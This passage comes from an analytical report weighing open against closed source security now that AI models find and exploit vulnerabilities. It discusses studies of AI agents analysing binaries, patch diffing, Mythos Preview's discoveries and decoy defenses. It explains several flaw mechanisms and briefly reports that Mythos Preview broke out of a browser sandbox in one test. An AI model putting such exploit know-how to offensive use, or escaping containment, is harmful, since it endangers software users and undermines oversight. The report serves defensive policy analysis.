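| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump | Network analysis | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All flaws in the 11 projects | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

All of this code was public, yet flaws lasted four times as long in Tcpdump as in Chromium, so open source code evidently varies a great deal in how much useful attention it gets. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, has also reported that vulnerabilities go undisclosed for over four years on average and are then usually fixed in just over a month. GitHub sells security tools and presented the figure as an opportunity to improve detection, but the independent measurements are similar. Schneier on Security's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*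 (2020) concluded that making code available for people to evaluate doesn't mean anyone has evaluated it.

The flaws that developers fixed were also getting older, by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that developers introduce flaws at least as fast as they fix them, while the code as a whole gets older. They thought it less likely that developers now introduce fewer flaws, leaving mostly old ones to find, because the distribution of flaw ages would then have changed shape, and it had not. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) likewise found flaws persisting longer in open source packages, despite signs of larger and more active communities.

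Outsiders cannot make the same measurement for closed software because its code history is private, so the average lifetime of its flaws could be shorter or longer than four years. The measured lifetimes also cover only flaws that have been found, and those still hidden may be much older.

### How fast vendors fix them

The evidence that open projects fix flaws sooner is a little better, although much of it is old. Hoepman and Jacobs cite research from 2001 suggesting that open source patches came out almost twice as fast as closed ones. The eight open packages also had a lower share of unpatched flaws in 2009, which is consistent with that.

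More recent data are hard to use for measuring how quickly vendors fix flaws, because public records usually give the date a flaw was published rather than the date the vendor learned of it. *Open Source, Open Threats?* tried to measure the time from disclosure to a patched release and found cases where the patch came out before the listed disclosure date. A vendor that learns of a flaw privately, takes a year to fix it and then announces the flaw and the patch together would appear to have fixed it immediately.

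### What attackers exploit

The main evidence against openness comes from Sam Ransbotham, then an assistant professor at Boston College, whose findings LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reported in 2010. He studied two years of alerts, about 400 million, from intrusion detection systems at 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. These systems watch network traffic for signs of known attacks. He classified the affected products as open or closed source and found that attempts to exploit flaws in open source software began about three days sooner and eventually reached about 50% more of their potential targets.

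This fits the view that source code helps attackers turn a published flaw into a working attack. It is weak evidence about flaws that only attackers know, because an intrusion detection system generally needs a description of an attack to recognise it. Ransbotham also found that flaws were more likely to be attacked once a description was available, which suggests that attackers were studying the descriptions too. Alerts record attempts rather than successful break-ins, so a company that patched within a day would appear in the data alongside one that never patched.

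Three days matter much more to an organisation that takes a month to update than to one that takes an hour. Ransbotham's result is therefore a good reason to install open source patches quickly, but a weaker reason to avoid open source.

Researchers can also use catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps one, and the security company VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject, keeps a larger one. Mosk combined the two and found that attackers exploit about 1% of published flaws within two or three months. Before Glasswing, the two-month rate was 1.8% for the participants' products and 0.9% for those of other firms outside China. The participants include makers of both open and closed software, and their products are all very widely used. Attackers seem to choose flaws largely by how many victims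 they can reach.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) examined 455 flaws for which there was dated evidence of both a patch and an attack. The patch had the earlier date in 307 cases, but this may overstate how often patches came first. The attack date was usually just the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and attackers may have been exploiting it long before that.

### Heartbleed and XZ

The statistics describe typical flaws. Two famous cases show in more detail how public review can fail. In both, outsiders eventually found the problem.

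OpenSSL is an open source library that encrypts a large part of the world's web traffic. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that its connection to another is alive by sending a short message, along with the message's length, and getting the same message back. From March 2012, OpenSSL did not check whether the stated length was true. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private keys. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and the public learned of it in April 2014 as Heartbleed.

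Heartbleed lasted two years in OpenSSL, a program that most of the internet relied on and very few people maintained. That is less than a third of the average lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues later measured for OpenSSL flaws, so people found it quickly by the project's standards. The scandal brought in money and developers. By the end of 2016 the project was making three times as many changes a month, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made its code considerably less complex. Anyone who judged OpenSSL by the number of reported flaws would have thought it was getting worse in the years when it improved most.

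XZ Utils is an open source compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on it, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 released two versions with a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let someone with the right key run commands through the service administrators use to log in remotely. Jia Tan hid the malicious code inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but missing from the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

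Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor about five weeks after the first of these releases. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to XZ. By then, the infected versions had mostly reached only test editions of Linux. Freund was not reviewing XZ's code at the time, so the case is poor evidence that reviewers will catch a determined saboteur. But he could trace the delay into the library because its code was open, and a customer with the same suspicion about a closed product would have found that much harder.

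Hoepman and Jacobs mention an earlier attempt like XZ, a backdoor disguised as an error check that Linux developers discovered in November 2003. They argue that such attacks exploit the way a project admits contributors, and that a closed project with equally weak controls would be just as exposed. A company that writes its own server chooses its programmers, so nobody can join under a false name by sending in helpful patches. But a dishonest employee is still a risk, and fewer people will see that employee's work.

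### What Mythos Preview found in old code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to look for vulnerabilities in well-known open source programs. They gave it a program and its source code on an isolated machine, with a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the staff assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

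Its oldest find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can tell the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. An attacker could crash the machine by combining several small mistakes:

1. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not the start.
2. If one report removed the only gap on the list and also caused OpenBSD to add a new one, the program tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.
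3. This should never happen, because the start of the range would have to be both below the gap and above every byte received so far.
4. The byte positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If an attacker chose a start about 2³¹ away from the real data, both of OpenBSD's comparisons gave the wrong answer, and the impossible condition came true.

The first mistake is harmless by itself, which helps explain why so many careful readers missed it. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, so the flaw was in the code for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it was still there when the 22 years that Shi and colleagues covered ended. Both studies were right that OpenBSD was improving, but their data could not include flaws that nobody had found yet.

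The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. FFmpeg divides each frame of video into numbered slices. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice", so if a frame has 65,536 slices, the program treats one of them as empty space and writes data where it shouldn't. Security researchers had tested FFmpeg for years by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random files and watching for crashes. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, and a random file almost never has 65,536. In Anderson's terms, this flaw had a probability Eᵢ so close to zero that millions of tests barely improved the chance of finding it. A reader who understands the code can find such a flaw without waiting for a random file to trigger it.

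The first of these flaws lets an attacker crash machines, and Carlini and colleagues thought the second would be hard to turn into a working attack. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another open source operating system, was much worse. It was in the part of the system that shares files over a network, and Mythos Preview wrote an attack that gave someone with no account on the machine complete control of it.

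Mythos Preview also found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates customers on a shared cloud server, even though the monitor was written in a memory-safe language. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection where necessary, and code that works directly with hardware requires this in places. The model could not build a working attack from the flaw. The finding is relevant to Cloudflare's case for Infire, which relies partly on the safety of the programming language Rust. An inference server also has to work closely with hardware, so its owner should check those parts of the code especially carefully.

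### Whether earlier scrutiny failed

These finds show that Raymond's slogan is not literally true. Anyone could have read the OpenBSD code for 27 years, and some very capable people did, without reporting the flaw. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A company should not assume that a component is free of serious flaws just because it is old, famous and public.

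The model's successes are much weaker evidence that earlier scrutiny achieved little. Carlini and colleagues say they chose these programs as a test partly because people had audited them so often that almost all the trivial flaws were gone. The successes also do not show how many flaws human readers and fuzzers had already removed.

The finds also don't show that closed code is in better condition. Anthropic searched mainly open source programs, and outsiders can date a flaw precisely only when a project's history is public, so the most striking examples were always likely to come from open source. Carlini and colleagues report that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Several of these are closed, and the model can also work on closed programs without their source code.

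Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look powerful, and when it published these results it could not give details of more than 99% of the flaws because they had not yet been fixed. Its claims about the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws are easier to trust, since other programmers can check the explanations against the code. Anthropic also paid outside specialists to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

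The number of potential readers now matters less for both sides than it did. A company with a private server can buy a thousand careful readings of its own code for the price of a used car. Mosk's results suggest that such private scrutiny works on a large scale. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, the Glasswing participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact ones.

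Outside researchers, the honest searchers in Park and Park's game, responded much as the game would predict. They had no access to Mythos Preview and now faced a strong rival in finding flaws in the participants' products, so they moved to products where they had a better chance of being first. Researchers who had previously worked only on the participants' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.

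Mosk also looked at whether the disclosures helped attackers. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change in a comparison with other large firms outside China, and the share falls whenever firms disclose more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number. The safer conclusion is that finding and publishing many more flaws did not bring more attacks in the first few months. The main comparison, with Chinese firms, is also weaker because those firms follow different disclosure rules, although the rules did not change around the launch.

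### Whether maintainers can keep up

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. The search had been running for only a few weeks, and Anthropic deliberately held back the most serious reports until people had checked them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with unconfirmed ones. The figure mostly shows that the model could find flaws much faster than people could check and repair them.

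Large companies seem to have coped with the increase in reported flaws. Mosk found that Glasswing participants fixed flaws as quickly as before, even with more than twice as many reported. But these companies are among the richest software producers in the world and could decide when to publish a flaw, advantages that volunteers who maintain software libraries don't have.

The systems that process vulnerability reports for open source projects are under strain. Saini reports in *Thought Leadership*, a 2026 review for the industry body OpenUK, that GitHub made more than 6,000 decisions a month on security advisories between March and May 2026 and still received more requests than it could review. Several companies now offer to help. OpenAI pays researchers to turn findings into accepted fixes in more than 30 projects, including Python and the download tool cURL, and an early five-day effort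 produced dozens of them. The security company Chainguard runs a pool called Athena, in which members share flaws before they become public. Chainguard said at Athena's launch in June 2026 that the pool had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches.

Sellers report these figures about their own products, and they are hard to interpret. Many findings are duplicates, so the two numbers do not mean Athena had fixed a tenth of the flaws. Saini points out that no vendor publishes the figures that would show whether the public benefits: the share of findings that leads to a fix in the original project, and how long after paying members everyone else receives the fix.

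Chainguard delivers some fixes to members first because attackers can now turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. Saini thinks this reasoning is "not obviously wrong", but the practice means that organisations able to pay get protection first for software that everyone uses. It also weakens a traditional argument for common components, that all users benefit from each other's discoveries. Cloudflare is a member of Athena, so it may receive fixes for some of the public libraries inside Infire before the volunteers who use the same code.

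## Secret source code when attackers have AI

Anderson's λ measures how much extra work a hidden design makes for someone looking for flaws. He cited an estimate of 3 to 5, which dates from before AI models could read code. How much of that extra work remains depends on what the attacker has. An attacker has the source code for vLLM, but only the binary for Windows. With Infire, Cloudflare's private server, an outsider has neither and can only send requests and look at the replies. People call both Windows and Infire closed, but nearly all the evidence about AI and closed software concerns programs like Windows.

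### From a binary to plausible source

A compiler discards much of what helps a human reader, including comments, variable names and how the programmer organised the data. A decompiler can turn the compiled program back into something like source code, but it replaces the missing names with meaningless labels and loses some details. Someone then has to work out what each part is for, which is slow work that AI models can now do.

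Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in closed source programs in early 2026. The model first reconstructed plausible source code from a program's binary. The staff then gave it both the reconstruction and the binary, and asked it to find vulnerabilities in the reconstruction. It was to check these against the binary where necessary, because a reconstruction can contain mistakes that the real program does not have. The staff then ran the model many times over the code, as they had with open source programs.

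They report that the model found flaws and wrote working attacks in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some of the flaws let an attacker crash servers remotely, take full control of a smartphone, or gain an administrator's powers on a desktop computer. Vendors had not fixed any of them, so Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints of two of the documents, which will later let readers confirm that the documents existed in April.

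The account omits how many closed programs the staff tried, how many flaws the model found in them and what the search cost. It also doesn't include a comparison with how the model would have done with the source code of the same programs. It is good evidence that withholding source code no longer stops a capable model from finding flaws, but it doesn't show how much the secrecy still slows one down.

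### Tests on Windows

Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, ran a controlled test on 20 Windows components that ordinary programs use to request work from more privileged services. Outside programs can call 379 functions in these components, and 64 of those functions were vulnerable. All the flaws involved timing. If two requests arrive at almost the same moment, one can release memory that the other is still using, and an attacker may be able to exploit this to gain the service's privileges.

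The researchers built SLYP, an agent in which an AI model chooses its own steps and uses tools. They compared it with two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, using the same underlying models. By default, the coding agents could read decompiled code but could not run test programs against Windows. SLYP could also trace connections between functions, look up how to start each service, and run tests and observe the results. In a second task, the agents received 40 suspected cases and had to confirm each one by making the service crash.

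| Agent | Model | Vulnerable functions found, out of 64 | False alarms | Cases confirmed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex with SLYP's tools | GPT-5.4 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| SLYP | Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 27 |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code with SLYP's tools | Opus 4.6 | 62 | 4 | 26 |

At best, SLYP confirmed 67.5% of the cases, while the default agents confirmed none, mainly because they lacked tools. With SLYP's tools they did almost as well as SLYP, and with only the ability to run test programs, each confirmed 13 cases. Anyone with a copy of Windows can set up similar tools, so a vendor should assume that serious attackers have them. Attackers may not need the best model either, since Haiku 4.5, a much weaker one, found 42 of the 64 functions inside SLYP. The best conventional analysis program found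 35 and raised 216 false alarms.

The perfect scores are somewhat inflated. For each component, the researchers counted an agent's best run out of three. They also built the answer key partly from flaws that the three agents had found, so a flaw that all of them missed would usually not count against any of them. Microsoft also publishes files that list the names of Windows functions, which made the binaries easier to read. Someone who steals a private program may not have such files.

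The flaws themselves are harder to dismiss. Without the source code, the researchers found 39 previously unknown Windows flaws, 15 of them outside the test. They reported the flaws to Microsoft and earned $203,000 in rewards.

### The same flaws with and without source

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct comparison. The team took 20 known flaws from ten open source projects, all of which make a program read or write past the end of a piece of memory. They gave some agents the source code and others only binaries with the names removed. They also counted false alarms in seven program versions that contained nine of the flaws.

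| Agent | What it had | Flaws found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Source | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with code-review instructions | Source | 5 | 77 |
| Codex | Source | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Code with binary-analysis instructions and tools | Binary | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas, the team's own system | Binary | 18 | 0 |

Two versions of Claude Code with extra instructions, one working from source code and the other from binaries, each found five flaws. They had only two of those flaws in common, so luck and method probably mattered more than access to the source. Without the extra instructions, Claude Code found seven flaws from source, but a difference of two means little in a set of 20.

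A missed flaw in a library called matio shows why source code helped so little. The library calculates how much memory to set aside by multiplying a number from a file by eight. If the number is large enough, the result overflows and the library sets aside too little. Claude Code found the right function in the source but missed the factor of eight and ruled out the flaw. Veritas found the flaw in the binary. It first used conventional analysis to trace how data from the file moved through the program, then gave the model only the functions on that path, and finally ran the program to check the model's finding.

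These numbers do not estimate λ, which compares the effort needed to find a flaw. If flaws get harder to find as a search continues, going from five to seven could take several times as much work. The team also compiled the programs without the optimisations that most commercial software uses, which left the binaries closer to the source. They did not test Veritas with access to the source code, so we don't know how much the code would help a good specialised system. Still, the results suggest that a better method can help an attacker far more than the source code would.

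Newer models may do better than either study indicates, since both used Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

### What still takes work

Some binaries remain hard for models to analyze. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 puzzles that require working out how a program operates to recover a secret string hidden in it. The best model, Opus 4.7, solved 62% and the worst solved 45%. On the hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but did not work out what it was doing or what input it required. Letting them spend more or keep trying fixed only 10% to 15% of the failures, so an attacker using these models could not have solved the rest that way.

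However, unlike most companies, puzzle authors make their programs confusing on purpose. A company could scramble its code, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* that this also makes analysis harder for the company's own developers, and that its effect on AI tools varies.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how an agent divides its effort when it has the source code. In 300 runs with a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, checking suspected flaws took 73.8% of the agent's time. Checking a suspicion took 11.1 times as much effort as forming one, and the agent abandoned 63% of the checks it started. Much of this checking involves running the program, which an attacker can do with a binary. An attacker without the source can therefore still do much of the work that takes the most effort.

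Defenders can make that work harder while keeping only a key secret. Zhang and colleagues' system, RedHerring, adds harmless decoys that look like vulnerabilities to public code. In one version, the owner chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N, along with a number A for which the equation x² ≡ A (mod N) has no solution. The dangerous-looking code runs only if an input x solves the equation, so it never runs. The owner can confirm this quickly using p and q, but for anyone else, confirming it is a hard mathematical problem.

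Across 33 projects and five models, agents with a fixed budget found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws when the code contained decoys. An agent that knew there might be decoys still found 37% fewer. Using decoys is much closer to Kerckhoffs's principle than keeping the source secret, because the method is public and the secret, a set of primes, is short. But honest researchers don't have the primes either, so decoys would waste their time as well.

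### Attackers who can only send requests

Neither Anthropic's account nor the studies of binaries measured how well AI attacks a private program over a network, which is probably much harder than attacking a copy. Carlini and colleagues worked on closed software only offline, using copies they could take apart. In Lee and colleagues' test, agents that could read a program but not experiment on it confirmed at most 2 of the 40 cases. An attacker who can only send requests cannot even read the program. They see little more than replies, errors and delays, and the owner can cut them off.

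Outsiders can usually study part of a private server. Infire, for example, uses public libraries and NVIDIA's driver, which attackers can search for flaws on their own machines for as long as they like. If an intruder or employee copies the compiled program, an attacker can study that too without the source code, as people already do with Windows. A company that relies on keeping its server secret should therefore guard the compiled program as carefully as the source code.

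### What patches reveal

When vendors of open or closed software publish a fix, anyone with the old and new versions can compare them to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. It wrote working attacks for more than half of those 40, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine.

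With closed software, an attacker has to compare binaries. David and Gervais (2026), in *Patch2Vuln*, tested an agent on 20 security updates for Ubuntu, a version of Linux, giving it the old and new binaries but no source code, security notices or web access. The agent located the repaired code in 10 of the 20 updates and correctly identified the type of flaw in 11. It was also given five pairs of versions with no security fix and reported no flaws in them.

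In seven of the ten failures, the software that compares binaries had not given the model the relevant code. The model recognised the fix in 10 of the 13 cases where it received that code. Better comparison tools could therefore help attackers considerably even if models stopped improving. The agent produced no crashes, but David and Gervais had limited it to safe local tests and had not asked it to write attacks.

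Vendors can make comparison harder by putting many changes in one update. One of the Ubuntu updates changed 496 functions, and the comparison software missed the ones that mattered. Open source maintainers have also buried security fixes among unrelated edits. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, argues that hiding fixes this way no longer works well, because fatigue doesn't limit how much a model can read. It gives two examples from July 2026, in which outsiders built working attacks on the Fastjson library and WordPress before the discoverers of the flaws had published their research. The outsiders in the Fastjson case started after the discoverers mentioned that the flaw existed.

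Something similar happened in October 2026 to PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to an estimate quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Its maintainers were preparing to fix two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how leaked details turned a routine update into an emergency, and some organisations took their websites offline as a precaution. The maintainers released the patches on 21 October. Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reported mass activity shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

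PHP's source code had been public all along. People learned from the leak that it contained something worth finding, and from the patches where to look. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. Their silence gave users little lasting protection, because the bug was still there when others found it.

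The attacks did less harm than many people feared. In the days after the release, SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. By the second week, the security analyst Sanabria had seen evidence of attacks on decoy servers but no breaches. The public attack programs did not seem to work, though two security companies had apparently built working ones and kept them private. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. So the source code, the patches and capable AI together did not immediately give every attacker a working attack. But in November, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) described a related flaw that reopened the same route after the first patches.

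With a bespoke server, outsiders can't learn about a flaw from its patch. When Cloudflare fixes its own code in Infire, they see neither the old version nor the new one. This advantage disappears if the flaw is in one of the public libraries Infire uses, because the library's maintainers will publish the fix, and Cloudflare then has to install it before someone exploits the flaw in Infire.

### Whether owners stay ahead

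The strongest defense of closed source is that owners can use the same AI tools as attackers, with more information. They have the full source, their own tests and the programmers who wrote the code. They can also search for flaws before release, and they can fix a doubtful line without proving that anyone could attack it.

Zheng and colleagues' comparison suggests that the source itself may be a small part of this advantage. Skipping the proof is also less useful than it sounds, because changing the code in response to every suspected flaw could easily introduce new ones. In the seven program versions with nine known flaws, Veritas at first flagged 623 suspected flaws, some of them duplicates. Checking them all would cost about $1,100 at the team's average of $1.79 each, which both an owner and an attacker with the binary could easily afford.

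The owner's more important advantages are being able to search first and to fix the flaws found, but these help only if the owner searches thoroughly. Microsoft always had the Windows source code, yet three researchers without it found 39 flaws. Mosk's data on the Glasswing companies, which include Microsoft, show that large firms can find and fix many more flaws once they have a strong model. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run but think attackers could benefit more at first. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the optimistic part of that forecast.

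AI also makes it easier for honest outsiders to examine closed products, and rewards like Microsoft's give them a reason to. In Park and Park's game, however, easier examination tends to bring in bad searchers first, so an owner who keeps source code secret may need to do more in-house review to keep the same protection.

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that make an attack tedious from those that block it, and expect AI to weaken the first kind much more. Once an attacker has the binary, keeping the source code secret mostly just makes the attack more tedious. In the Linux kernel, whose source is public, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. The kernel's several layers of defenses kept it from turning any of them into a working remote attack, even after several thousand scans. A sandbox around an inference server can add another layer, although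 Mythos Preview also broke out of a browser's sandbox in one test.

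## Withdrawing source code that was already public

Cloudflare never published Infire's code, so outsiders would have to steal it to study it. But an organisation that closes code it has already published can hide only what it writes afterwards, because anyone may have kept a copy of the earlier code, and open source licences generally let people keep using and sharing it.

An old copy of the code can stay useful to attackers for years. Flaws in the projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted about four years on average, so many flaws in the last public version will probably still be in the running system a year later. The copy becomes less accurate as programmers change the code. Outsiders can no longer see new flaws, or the fixes that would have shown them where the old ones were. Honest researchers can still search the old copy, but they can't tell whether a flaw they find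 is still in the system.

In spring 2026 two organisations closed public code, and both gave AI as the reason.

### Cal.com

Cal.com, which makes software for booking meetings, closed its main codebase in April 2026 after championing open source for five years. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet, who runs the company, compared open code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". Breaking into a program used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now AI can systematically scan a whole public codebase. Pumfleet also worried that AI security scanners each reported different vulnerabilities, so Cal.com could not tell when its code was secure.

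Pumfleet gave another reason in a panel discussion the next month (*Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, 2026). Mythos might be able to break Cal.com's code, but the company had no access to the model and couldn't use it to find the flaws first. Most attackers didn't have Mythos either, but Pumfleet feared that a Chinese company would release an equally capable model for anyone to download.

One of Pumfleet's examples is weaker than it sounds. The announcement cites a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" for which AI wrote working attacks within hours. The example seems to combine two of Mythos Preview's discoveries, a 27-year-old flaw that crashes OpenBSD and an attack that took complete control of FreeBSD.

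Cal.com left a version called Cal.diy open for hobbyists, under a licence that allows almost any use. Pumfleet wrote that the company's own version had diverged from it significantly, with major rewrites of how it logs users in and handles their data. Attackers would probably be most interested in those parts, so closing the code hides a good deal if Cal.com rewrote them in private. But any flaw in the code the two versions still share remains visible to everyone, and the hobbyists who run Cal.diy still face the risk Pumfleet described.

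Pumfleet hoped to return to open source one day, but there is no sign that Cal.com has done so. OpenAlternative's directory entry, *Cal.com*, lists Cal.diy as the community edition. Mann, a user of the product, describes Cal.diy in his notes, *Cal.com*, as the open source part that the company left behind.

### NHS England

NHS England, which oversees the public health service in England, had far more public code. The undated directory page *NHS England* lists 1,287 repositories (online folders that hold a project's code and its history), 371 of them active. On 29 April 2026 the organisation told staff to make all its repositories private by default, with a deadline of 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and the organisation's Engineering Board would approve public access only for an explicit and exceptional need.

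In the internal order, quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), NHS England reasoned that public repositories could reveal code, design decisions and configuration details, and that this mattered more now that models such as Mythos could read and reason about code on a large scale. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the impact of AI.

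According to HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, the order followed a warning from researchers who had access to Mythos. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, who runs the non-profit Software Stewardship Lab, had told NHS England that the lab had found flaws in open source software the health service used. Harbuz thought the flaws could seriously affect public services, but said restricting access to the code "will not improve security". The flaws were "not unique to the NHS". If they were in common components, making NHS England's own repositories private would not hide them.

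NHS England may have been losing interest in open source before Mythos. Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025) reported in December that it had taken down its open source policy. A spokesperson said this was part of a regular clean-up of the website.

Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that the closure was a sensible temporary step. Abed expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. Most public reaction was hostile. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public bodies to publish their code, objected to the closure in *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026). It argued that attackers could still study the running services and the libraries they used, while independent experts could no longer inspect the code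 and report problems.

Other people already had copies of the code that NHS England withdrew. In *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from open source*, Eden (2026) wrote in mid-May that the organisation had closed nearly 200 repositories and that a friend had archived all of them. Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, a now-defunct digital unit of the health service, had helped write the policies that NHS England was abandoning. *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) describes a public archive of code that various UK government bodies have withdrawn, mostly website code, scripts for statistical reports and odd pieces of server software. Most of this would be of little use to an attacker, so closing it does not add much protection.

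NHS England has not reversed course. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, reported on 23 November that at least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September. About a third of the organisations' public repositories had gone since May, including code for vaccination and screening services, though some may have closed or moved for other reasons. About two thirds were still public six months after an order that was supposed to allow this only in exceptional cases.

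### The government's guidance

On 14 May, three days after NHS England's deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. The document does not name NHS England, but Kimmich and John (2026) call it a direct rebuttal of the organisation in *Open by Default After AI*, an analysis that favours open source.

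GDS tells public bodies to keep code open by default and to close it only if publication would create a specific, credible route to harm. For each exception, a team should write a short threat model, which states:

- who the attacker is
- what publishing the code would add to what the attacker can already do
- how that could realistically lead to harm.

Exceptions should be narrow and have a time limit, and someone should periodically decide whether to renew them.

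A team can use this exception only after its system meets a minimum standard. The system needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, automatic checks on the libraries it uses and agreed deadlines for patches. Its repositories must contain no passwords or keys. If a team can't meet this standard, its leaders should give it more staff or shut the system down rather than make the code private, which leaves the flaws in place and can make fixing them seem less urgent. GDS also warns that closure can become a "one-way door". Private code tends to become less safe to publish over time, so reopening it takes more and more work.

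GDS concedes that source code "modestly" reduces attackers' uncertainty and speeds up their analysis, and that AI may increase this effect. It argues that the existence of flaws and the speed of patching usually matter much more. That is plausible for a well-maintained service, but GDS cites only "user research" and does not measure either effect. The studies that found source code added little gave their agents the binary instead, and outsiders usually have no binary of a government web service. Source code could therefore help them considerably more than "modestly" suggests.

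The guidance is not law, and Kimmich and John note that NHS England has a lot of independence from central government. Other public bodies have continued to open their code. *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source* (Stevens, 2026) explains that the housing ministry published the code of a system for managing data about its refugee housing scheme so that other organisations could reuse the work. The ministry still allows exceptions for security.

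### Sharing the cost of AI audits

Organisations that use the same open program can share the cost of having AI search it for flaws. If 100 organisations had equally split the bill for Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000, each would have paid less than $200. The owner of a closed program pays the whole bill, but attackers don't have the same access to the code.

To compare these effects, suppose a program has 40 flaws, each audit finds half of those that remain, and the owner fixes every flaw found. An attacker with the source code also finds half of the remaining flaws, while one who can only send requests finds a tenth.

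| Audits | Flaws left | Attacker with source finds | Attacker without source finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A closed program with one audit leaves an attacker 2 flaws to find. An open program needs four audits to leave fewer. With these numbers, openness is safer only if it attracts at least three more audits than the owner would have paid for alone. That seems likely for vLLM, which many large companies depend on, though each of them would prefer the others to pay. It is much less likely for a program with only one important user, and some of the people who do examine the code could be attackers.

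The last column is too optimistic for code that was once public. Attackers who kept a copy can still find half of the remaining old flaws, so at first the owner gains almost no protection from closing the code and loses future outside audits. The protection grows only as the owner replaces the old code.

Cal.com's scanners gave conflicting results, which fits the assumption that different audits find different flaws. That is a reason to run several scanners whether or not the code is open. An owner can pay to run them all, but outsiders sometimes scan open code for free.

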